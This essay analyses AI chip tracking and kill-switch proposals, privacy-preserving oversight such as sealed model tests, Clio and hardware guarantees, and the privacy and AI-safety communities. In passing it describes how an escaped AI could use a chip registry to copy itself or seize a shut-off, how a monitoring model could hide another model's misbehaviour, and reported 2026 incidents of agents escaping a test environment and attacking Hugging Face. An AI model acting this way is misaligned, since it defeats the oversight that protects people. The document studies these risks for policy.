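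Part of Nvidia's account of this history is imprecise. Nvidia writes that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, whereas Blaze's best-known discovery let users avoid a wiretap. But Nvidia's point about central weak points is good, because the government would have kept a copy of every key.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that it doesn't want backdoors or kill switches either. It argues that the Clipper chip let the government read messages, whereas a location check cannot reveal what a chip computes. The Clipper chip also needed new hardware and used a secret design, while a location check could come in a software update that the chip's owner can inspect.

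The reply also uses Nvidia's own statement against it, that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's sentence. Nvidia was describing features that the owner can switch off, such as the one that finds a lost phone. A legally required check is not optional, so the quotation does not show that Nvidia had accepted the principle.

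The companies' technical objection was weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act and has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could of course meet them. This is only Foster's account. He told MIT Technology Review that they never put it in writing, and Infobae reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Other evidence also suggests that companies can track chips. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked the location of its own AI chips. Nvidia confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in December 2025, could show which country a chip was in.

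Politics then changed much faster than the technology. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Huang returned 11 days later. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that American officials could check which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for those who refuse.

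In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nvidia can track its customers' chips and still consistently oppose kill switches. But the episode shows that a commercial ally can be unreliable. In the 1990s, companies and civil liberties groups both opposed the Clipper chip, for partly different reasons. Nvidia appealed to liberty while tracking threatened its sales, and within weeks of a scandal it was requiring some customers to accept tracking. A privacy group that depended on Nvidia to win this argument would have lost much of that support in November.

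### How close is the comparison?

| | Clipper chip | Location check | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others gain | The content of calls | A chip's rough position | The power to stop a chip |
| Who uses the hardware | Anyone with such a phone | Mostly data-centre companies | Mostly data-centre companies |
| Who holds the key | Two government agencies | The chip itself | Whoever issues licences |
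| What a key thief could do | Listen to calls | Fake one chip's position | Issue false licences |

A chip's location reveals far less than a conversation. It also reveals less than a phone's location, because an AI chip stays in a rack, while a phone travels with its owner and can show that they visit a mosque or a clinic. If the electricity company bought AI chips for its complaints agent, a location check would show that the chips were in its building, but nothing about the customers or their complaints.

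However, the Act could create a more informative record than location checks would. Huizenga's amendment lets the Secretary of Commerce keep a list of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and require companies to supply the information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the data stays with companies unless there is a problem to report. That description is too reassuring if the June wording survives. If the electricity company were outside the United States, it could appear on an American government list even though nobody suspected it of anything.

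The list would mostly contain companies, universities and public bodies, because a single data-centre chip can cost as much as a car, whereas the Clipper chip was meant for anybody's phone. Some privacy groups may still object on behalf of small organisations abroad, such as a newspaper that runs its own AI model because it doesn't trust a cloud company with its sources. They could reasonably ask for the list to be used only for export enforcement and for old entries to be deleted. The amendment requires officials to consult privacy experts, but it sets neither limit.

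A location check seems to pose less of a security risk than the Clipper system did. Clipper needed a store of keys, and anyone who stole it could have decrypted calls. With a location check, each chip keeps its own key. A smuggler who stole one could fake that chip's location, but the theft wouldn't expose the owner's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check could use channels through which chips already report their condition, so it would not open a new route into the chips. That seems right for a well-made check, though any extra software can contain mistakes.

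The government's list is a better target because it would show where much of the world's AI computing outside the United States is located. A saboteur could use it to choose buildings to attack, and an AI that had escaped control could use it to look for places to run copies of itself. People who want databases kept separate to limit what an AI can learn have a reason to want this list kept small and well protected.

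An operating licence would create a much more dangerous weak point. If licences last 30 days, with renewals spread evenly over the month, an attack that shuts the issuing office for three days would stop a tenth of all the chips from working. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day. Longer licences are safer for honest users, but a smuggler could use a chip for up to a month before a 30-day licence expired. Nvidia's warning about hospitals and air-traffic systems that depend on its processors would be a fair objection to a careless licensing scheme, but it is exaggerated as an objection to the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips for AI data centres and doesn't require a shut-off.

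The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also defends location checks by pointing out that companies already collect more revealing data. Data-centre operators record the power use and temperature of each chip, and patterns of power use could show when someone is training a model. But this argument supports Whittaker's complaint as much as it supports the Act, because a campaigner who dislikes surveillance would conclude that both the company and the government should collect less.

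### Could tracking grow into a shut-off?

When Foster first described his plan in 2025, he wanted not only to locate chips but also to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The Act left out the licence check. In November 2026 he said he would propose it again the following year, in a bill requiring licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before going online, Infobae reports.

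The fear that tracking will lead to a shut-off has a basis, because one of the Act's own sponsors has announced that as the next step. He has a practical reason, because an official who uses a location check to find a smuggled chip in Shenzhen still can't do anything to it. That will seem more frustrating with each chip found.

The Act also has a procedure for adding requirements. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Secretary would study possible improvements within two years of passage and then every year for three more years. Each study could lead to a new requirement within another two years. If the Act became law in December 2026, officials could still be adding mechanisms in 2033 without another vote in Congress. The studies would have to cover ways of preventing "unauthorized use", and these could easily include an operating licence.

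The Action Fund overstates the clause it quotes when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause says that the Act may not be read as requiring kill switches, so there is no duty to order them, but this isn't clearly a ban. A court might still stop a Secretary who tried to impose one, since the Act mainly requires mechanisms that detect illegal diversion. Civil liberties groups that accept location checks but fear a shut-off could ask Congress to add a sentence forbidding kill switches, and the Action Fund would have little reason to object because it says the Act already forbids them.

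Past growth in government powers doesn't prove that this one will grow. Licensing would meet stronger resistance than tracking, because foreign buyers could accept a check on their chips' location but still refuse chips that Washington could shut off. CSIS warns that badly designed controls could damage the trust on which American chip sales depend. The same commercial argument helped defeat the Clipper chip, and it gets stronger as controls get stricter.

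### Home graphics cards

A personal computer with a good graphics card can run a small AI model, and many people use such cards to play games. The Act would not apply to these cards. Huizenga's amendment requires the Secretary to keep revising the list of chips so that it covers only those meant for data centres.

The exemption makes the comparison with the Clipper chip much weaker, but it may be hard to keep if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose better methods each year halve the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. A model that takes 16,000 chips now would take 500 in five years and about 16 in ten. To prevent such training, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller buyers, and eventually people with a few cards at home. Chip controls would then reach into private homes, as a Clipper phone would have done.

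The figures are invented, and the newest models will probably still need large data centres. But someone who supports chip controls because they affect only big companies should decide in advance what to do if that stops being true. They could accept that the control has reached its limit and spend more on defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or they could extend the control, which leads back to Bostrom's tags and cameras.

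### Watching chips instead of people

Supporters of chip controls often present them as the alternative to watching people. The argument is a good one for the training of AI models. Counting the chips in large data centres intrudes far less than searching a billion people's conversations, because a government can do it without learning who asked a chatbot about an illness. Limits on chips also still work if users encrypt everything.

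Chip controls work less well once somebody has trained the model. A person who wants help with a pathogen needs access to one copy of a capable model, not thousands of chips, so a provider would still have to watch for misuse or withhold the dangerous abilities. Chip controls can therefore replace only some surveillance of users. They could also add to it if usage reports became detailed enough to show the government what a chip was computing and for whom. Engineers have proposed designs that reveal much less.

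The opposite claim, that controlling chips invites tyranny, is weak against a location check, which can't stop anyone from using a chip, but much stronger against remote shut-off. A ruler could shut off a rival's AI systems just before an election, or threaten to cut off an allied country that depended on American chips. The EFF raised a similar fear about the shutdown mechanism in California's SB 1047.

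A government can already close a data centre by sending the police or having its electricity cut off. A remote shut-off might need only one official, whereas the existing methods need many people, some of whom may refuse an unlawful order, and the public can usually see what is happening.

For loss of control, however, the reason to want a shut-off is its speed. If an AI were copying itself from one data centre to another, nobody would want to wait for the police to reach each building. A shut-off that needed the agreement of several independent bodies would be slower, but it would be harder for a ruler to abuse and harder for the AI to take over. An AI that controlled the shut-off could use it against the systems defending people from that AI.

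The Chip Security Act does none of this. It can't stop a chip, and it doesn't apply inside the United States, where the leading American companies do much of their training. It therefore does little directly to prevent loss of control. It might help more indirectly, because governments that wanted to agree on a limit to dangerous training would first need to know where the chips were. A halt like the one MIRI wants would be almost impossible to enforce without that knowledge.

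## Can oversight reveal only what it needs to?

A government enforcing a limit on dangerous training would need to know what AI chips were doing as well as where they were. But few developers would show a foreign inspector their code, data or model. AI companies have a similar problem with their customers, who don't want strangers reading their chats to look for misuse. In both cases, an inspector might be able to check for violations or misuse without seeing the underlying data.

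### Answers without the data

A doorman who checks a driver's licence needs to know only whether the visitor is old enough to come in, but the card also shows a name, an address and an exact date of birth. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They also describe a copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can keep it and use it for something else. Appointing a trusted overseer doesn't solve either problem, because the overseer then sees everything and somebody has to watch the overseer.

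Structured transparency is a way to limit what oversight reveals. People decide in advance who may learn which fact, from which data and for what use, and then build a system that enforces the decision. For example, an airport sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no explosives without revealing what is in it.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the electricity company's complaints agent has ever opened a personnel file. An inspector could take away the agent's whole log, including every customer's complaint. Or software could search the log on the company's own computers and report only how many times the agent had opened one, such as 14. The regulator would then need proof that the software had searched the real log and that nobody had changed the result.

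Three techniques apply this idea to AI:

| | Summaries of chats | Sealed tests of a model | Proofs about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector learns | Common topics and how common they are | Test results | Whether a training run kept to a rule |
| What stays hidden | Individual chats | The model's weights, and the tests | Weights, data and code |
| Whom people must trust | The AI company and its summarising model | The makers of the chips and the sealed software | Everyone who designs, makes and inspects the chips |
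| Maturity | In regular use | Small pilots | Mostly designs on paper |

### A sealed test of Gemini

The weights of a leading AI model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out, so developers don't want to give them to outside testers. Testers don't want to share their questions either, because a developer could train its model to pass.

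Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot on 27 August in which two organizations tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The first was AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent audits of AI, and the second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The tests ran inside a sealed area of Google's cloud servers, using confidential computing. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses.

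Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, which in a test like this would mean:

- Input privacy: neither side sees what the other puts in.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the results to the weights or the questions.
- Input verification: the testers can tell that they are testing Gemini and not a better-behaved substitute.
- Output verification: both sides can tell that the results came from the agreed test.
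- Flow governance: neither side can change the arrangement alone.

Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the testers relied on sealed hardware to keep out the company whose model they were testing. The model was also a small one from 2025, far from Google's most capable. Still, the method has advanced since an earlier trial with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that an open-source model was used in that trial in place of Anthropic's own.

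A developer could pass the test with one model and then sell another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that addresses this by running the tests in sealed hardware and publishing signed results in a public registry. Users can then check that they are talking to the model that passed. The prototype used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

Questioning a model shows only how it behaves, so testers may also want to know what data it was trained on. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined on a demonstration in which outsiders could query a private training dataset without getting access to the data. An inspector could use a similar system to check whether a dataset contained certain papers on pathogens.

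### Summaries of chats that nobody reads

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and summarises it without private details. If a nurse gives her name and village and asks about her divorce, the summary might say "asks for advice on divorce law".
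2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few people or conversations.
4. A second model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any description that still contains them.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, but only 84% of artificial chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to the quality of those chats, but Clio may be less accurate where safety staff need it most.

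They also tested its privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries, but none of the final descriptions did. A model made these judgments, and it had scored 98% on a separate set of examples.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although each request looked harmless on its own. It also helped Anthropic discover that its safety filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a CV or were playing Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such errors means fewer innocent people come under suspicion.

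However, Anthropic removes some of the protections when it uses Clio for safety. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts, since it would be hard to ban anyone without doing so. The good privacy results therefore apply to the research version, not the safety version, which is much closer to ordinary monitoring. The safety version still looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, such as one person designing a pathogen.

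In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the research version, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions, and the teams saw only categories and percentages. Protecting privacy this way made mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading categories, and the Oxford researchers could not read the conversations to check.

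Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results before publication. In two weeks they failed to identify any user, though they linked one group of chats to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) is less reassuring. It describes an attack on a local copy of Clio running on Claude models. With 1,000 other chats in the system, the researchers inferred the patient's illness in 39% of artificial medical chats, compared with 22% by guessing. With 100,000 other chats, they could extract the illness from only 2%, but with complete confidence. The attack requires an outsider to plant conversations, which Anthropic considers possible but far too much trouble for the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that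 a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

Clio hides conversations from people, but a Claude model still reads every chat in the sample, and the analysts depend on its summaries. If that model were misaligned, it could omit evidence of another model's misbehaviour. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to rely only on a company's own models to monitor each other.

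### How a chip could vouch for a training run

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This "guarantee processor" would keep a trustworthy record of what the chip did and could stop it from breaking a rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think rival countries could use such devices to check whether they are keeping their promises to each other.

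Suppose two countries agree that any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must take certain hacking tests during training. (An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size.) Each chip's guarantee processor counts the chip's operations and signs the total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how software can add up the signed totals for the whole run and start the tests at the agreed intervals. The other country receives a signed statement that the run followed the rule, but never sees the code, data or weights.

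The totals are hard to add up. A single chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach the limit, so developers use thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a trustworthy report from one chip might therefore give auditors too little information. A developer could also describe one large run as ten small ones. The paper suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could help to prove which chips worked together.

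The rule also has to be precise enough for a machine to check. A guarantee processor can count operations or confirm that a test took place, but it can't determine whether a developer took reasonable care or whether a model would deceive its operators. Someone would have to turn such questions into automatically scored tests, and a model might then behave well only during the tests. Keeping the test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested, as current models often do.

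### Can anyone trust the sealed hardware?

The auditors who found security flaws in WhatsApp's sealed servers were looking for ways to read users' messages. Securing checks on AI training is harder, because the party suspected of cheating owns the chips and can take them apart in private. If that party is a national government, it might have years and a large laboratory to do so.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are good enough. Chipmakers hurry to release new products, and their customers can't easily judge how secure a chip is. The science of physical defences is also less developed than that of encryption. Each country would fear a hidden weakness in the other's design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards.

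One of their solutions uses two guarantee processors, each from a rival bloc. The device would shut down if the two disagreed, so neither bloc could cheat through its own processor alone. They also propose inspecting a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, the chance of inspecting at least one of them would be 63% (one minus 0.999 to the thousandth power). The chance would be under 10% for 100 tampered devices and over 99% for 5,000.

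Sampling would therefore work quite well against a secret training run, which needs many chips. It would hardly protect against theft of a finished model. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to break into only one device to extract the model.

### Vitalik Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants both strong privacy and a way to slow down AI. In his essay *Why I support privacy* (2025), he defends tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could use one to prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

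Buterin had described his proposal for slowing AI a few months earlier, in *d/acc: one year later*. He would prefer to start by making people legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to gain time to prepare. Large-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that shut it down unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided new signatures every week.

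The same signatures would work for every device. The three bodies could not secretly switch off one company's chips or spare another's, and they wouldn't need to know who owned a chip or what it was computing. Buterin adds that the chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make secret exceptions even harder.

Buterin's plan reveals so little because it doesn't inspect anything. It can't tell a dangerous training run from a hospital's research, so it has to stop both. This protects individual companies from a vindictive official, but any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. An attack that kept one of them offline for a week would do the same. The plan trades the risk of surveillance for the risk of a widespread shutdown, which someone might accept if they fear loss of control of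 AI more than an unnecessary shutdown.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

An inspector who gets only the answer to an agreed question may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. OpenAI discovered its agent's visit to Australia's Medicare portal by searching old records. If it had kept only the answers to a fixed list of questions, it might never have learned of the visit, because few people would have thought to ask about it.

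Clio can find unexpected problems, as its designers intended, but only if enough people cause them, and catastrophic risk may come from one agent acting within a few hours. A company can reduce this difficulty by keeping full records sealed for a limited time and opening the relevant part only after an alarm, ideally with the agreement of someone outside the company. The data still exists while it is sealed, so a thief or a court might get it. Structured transparency can replace much routine inspection, but someone will usually have to look at the records to investigate an accident.

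### How small leaks add up

Answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when someone combines them. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium, but omits the "high" figure because it is too small to publish. Anyone can subtract the published figures from 100% and learn that one conversation showed high frustration.

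Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random error to each published figure. Suppose the error is large enough that one report can raise the odds that a particular person is in the data by no more than 10%. In the worst case, 50 reports on the same people could raise those odds to about 117 times their original value (1.1 to the fiftieth power), so an inspector needs a limit on the number of questions as well as on how much each answer reveals.

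Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply this kind of guarantee to Clio's written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees. Anthropic also takes a new random sample for each outside study, which should make it harder to combine the studies' results.

### Would privacy advocates accept such checks?

A government could build a sealed search of everyone's chats that returned only the names of people planning a protest. It would reveal only one fact about each person, but it would still be a tool of repression. Trask and colleagues concede that their methods are "morally agnostic" and that people must ask for whom an arrangement is ideal. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless hardware checks could give governments a new way to increase surveillance.

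The choice of question therefore matters as much as the secrecy of the data. Trask and colleagues suggest sharing control with outside groups, including privacy campaigners, so that nobody could change the question without their consent. This would protect people from a company that quietly widened its purposes, but less so from a government that could replace the groups or change the law.

Some privacy advocates will object even to a search that leaks nothing, because people who ask a chatbot about suicide may not want any machine to classify them. The objection is stronger when a search is cheap and disturbs nobody, because it is then easy to repeat and extend. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could analyse 100,000 conversations for about $49. Anthropic consulted civil liberties experts while developing Clio, including about government access to the data.

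These objections are much weaker against tests of models and checks on training runs. Neither has to involve the public's conversations, and the secrets they protect belong mostly to large companies. A privacy campaigner can support sealed tests of Gemini without contradiction while opposing sealed searches of what people ask it.

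## What do the two communities say about each other?

Privacy campaigners and people who fear an AI catastrophe could agree on sealed tests of models, but they often speak of each other with suspicion. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) quotes the remark and considers it exaggerated, but truer than one might wish.

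AI ethics covers issues beyond privacy, such as biased hiring software. But many privacy groups share AI ethicists' main complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now.

### Privacy groups before and after the summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Guariglia told Congress that the EFF's greatest worries about government AI included a general-purpose model that compiles everything known about citizens from many sources, and officials who approve its conclusions without checking them. On 7 July, Jue (2026) asked readers of *Help EFF Cut the AI Hype* to join the EFF while companies "furiously jam AI tools into their veins and your eyeballs". As a membership appeal, it is better evidence of the EFF's tone than of its policy.

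By September the break-ins were in the news. On the 18th, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on independent oversight and an AI "kill switch". Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, welcomed it as a way to start "a much-needed dialogue" and accepted that Californians feel real anxiety about AI. The EFF had become readier to discuss the fear, but it still put present harms such as biased algorithms in employment first, writing that the most immediate concerns "are not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence". It is fair to call superintelligence "sci-fi" so far, but rogue agents had already broken into real companies.

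The ACLU used AI leaders' warnings to argue against a Senate cryptocurrency bill, without saying whether it believed them. The bill would have let companies testing AI seek waivers from financial regulators' rules, including those on privacy. On 15 September Jina John, its senior policy counsel on AI, objected that Congress should not endanger people's rights "at the very moment that AI leaders are warning of catastrophic risks" (ACLU (2026)).

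EPIC has spent the year defending state AI laws against the Trump administration. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC called the White House's March plan "heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". It also complained that Colorado's rewritten AI law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". An AI safety group could have made either criticism, but EPIC's argument is mostly about who may make the rules, and Colorado's law did not address escaped AI agents.

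The Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, comes closest to asking for what people who fear losing control of AI want. On 5 October the Center's Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, called for safeguards on "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as on public releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, quote him to support rules for development and testing, which they want because the agents in the summer's incidents were not yet on sale. Toh works on national security, so he may also mean secret government uses.

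### How likely is loss of control?

In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That month, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. In November, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view among surveyed AI researchers as "something like a 10% chance" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

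These are opinions that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) replies that experts have not reached a consensus on extinction. It adds that follow-up analyses traced the summer's incidents more to poor engineering and oversight than to mysterious new abilities, and that known security practices can reduce such flaws.

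Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The left-wing magazine's choice of headline suggests that opinion has moved among people who usually distrust Silicon Valley.

Cotra and the editorial could both be right about the cause. A badly built test environment let the agents out, and the agents then organised an attack nobody had asked for. Cotra and the editorial disagree about whether better engineering will be enough as models improve.

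Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. The editorial's view would be more plausible if the break-ins stopped once companies built much stronger test environments, and Cotra's would be if agents kept getting out of well-built ones. But a year without reported break-ins would be ambiguous, because Cotra also warns that later agents might hide their tracks better and that companies might cover up what they find. Compulsory incident reports and outside investigations would therefore help sceptics of catastrophe as much as believers, since neither group can support its case well without them.

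### Which harm should come first?

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said in an older Slate interview that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others. She argued that a society that acts only when a threat reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" treats everyone else's injuries as too small to count. Her argument isn't mainly about the probability of catastrophe. The interview, which Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length, predates the incidents of 2026, so it doesn't show what she makes of them.

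Her argument works well against anyone who dismisses present harms as trivial. It is weaker as a reason to set aside the risk of extinction, because extinction would kill low-wage workers too, and the people who warn of it want to act before anyone is hurt. Her point about attention still holds. If a legislature holds only one AI hearing in a year and devotes it to superintelligence, that hearing will not cover the disabled man whose benefits an algorithm has cut off.

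Disagreements about priorities often rest on disagreements about facts. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate and multiplies it by eight billion people gets 800 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost anything else. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million gets 8,000, and might reasonably put biased hiring or police surveillance first. Better evidence could bring these two closer together, but it couldn't persuade someone who rejects the multiplication and thinks a certain injury to a person alive today deserves priority over a small chance of a much larger one.

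Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, make a related objection based on human rights. They argue that companies and experts present risk as a property of the model, even though people have chosen which harms to name and measure. That choice favours technical fixes over compensation for people whose rights AI has already violated. This is a fair criticism of a safety test that scores a model on pathogens but doesn't count the people who have lost jobs or homes because of it, though it doesn't show that the pathogen test is unnecessary.

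At least some safety organisations also consider present harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, has a section on "Current Harms" as well as one on "Existential Safety".

### Are the warnings a distraction?

Some critics think AI companies profit from the fear of catastrophe. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the European group AlgorithmWatch in April, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the companies with cigarette makers, whose executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they built. He points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 kept to it.

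The summer's incidents did not end this suspicion. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the executives' apocalyptic talk "a misdirection play" and complains that they behave like passive witnesses to a danger of their own making. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the use of AI in war, which already kills people. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), which quotes her, notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years.

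A company can exploit a true warning, so its motives don't settle how dangerous AI is. Its motives do matter for deciding who should write the rules, and outsiders can judge them partly by whether the company keeps promises that cost it money. Kayser-Bril's example from 2023 counts against the companies, but OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most advanced models in September 2026, five months after he wrote, counts slightly in their favour.

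Privacy groups don't trust the government much either. Guariglia sided with Anthropic in the dispute over the Pentagon's demands, and asked Congress to step in because the military was trying to override the company's guardrails. EPIC would rather rely on state legislatures than on the president. Most people who want a government to be able to shut down dangerous AI would have to explain to both groups why it wouldn't abuse that power. Past abuses can show how large the danger is, but someone still has to judge whether a government or a company is the worse custodian.

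According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI but calls "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger. Here he sounds much like a privacy campaigner. Whittaker objects that a handful of companies hold detailed files on billions of people and also supply the infrastructure that institutions run on. Neither is describing a machine with its own aims, but a measure that kept those files and that infrastructure apart would also hinder an AI that tried to combine them.

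### Marc Rotenberg and Bruce Schneier

A few privacy advocates have argued that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Marc Rotenberg fought the Clipper chip, founded EPIC and now leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). In a letter of 20 March 2023, he and Merve Hickok warned that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could carry out mass surveillance by linking images to identities and building profiles. They also wrote of "catastrophic outcomes" and asked for a pause so that society could act "before we lose control" (CAIDP (2023)).

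Ten days later the group filed a complaint, CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The complaint asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of GPT-4 and require independent evaluation. It relied on ordinary consumer law, under which a product must not be unfair or deceptive. NBC New York reported that Rotenberg also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause.

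The FTC opened an investigation that July, according to press reports that CAIDP cites, but in November the group was still asking for an order against OpenAI. Rotenberg's argument is still a useful example because he asked for a halt on the grounds of secrecy, profiling and the missing safety assessment, without needing a theory of superintelligence.

In May 2023, Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction from AI. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not expect AI to cause extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and wished he had paid more attention to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

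In the same post, he also says people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, because these systems act on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw defeats every copy. His concern comes from security engineering and doesn't assume that an AI has goals of its own. Both men's statements date from 2023, so neither is evidence of how the incidents of 2026 changed minds.

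### Should AI safety groups seek these allies?

On 16 March 2023, Gideon Futerman argued for an alliance in *We are fighting a shared battle*, which he wrote as Deogin (2023). He says the question is "all about power" and claims that the same few companies drive both the present harms and the possible catastrophes, so people who disagree about the danger can still want the same restraints. He aimed the essay at people who already think the risks are too high. Someone who expects no powerful AI soon and doesn't care much about present harms has no reason to accept his argument.

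One objection comes from people in AI safety, who have asked whether they would fund work on present harms because it does the most good or only to win goodwill for later laws on extinction risk. If they only want goodwill, their new allies may notice. Another comes from a reader commenting on Transformer, who argues that the movement must also win over the populist right and will fail if it looks like one more part of a "lefty-activist omnicause".

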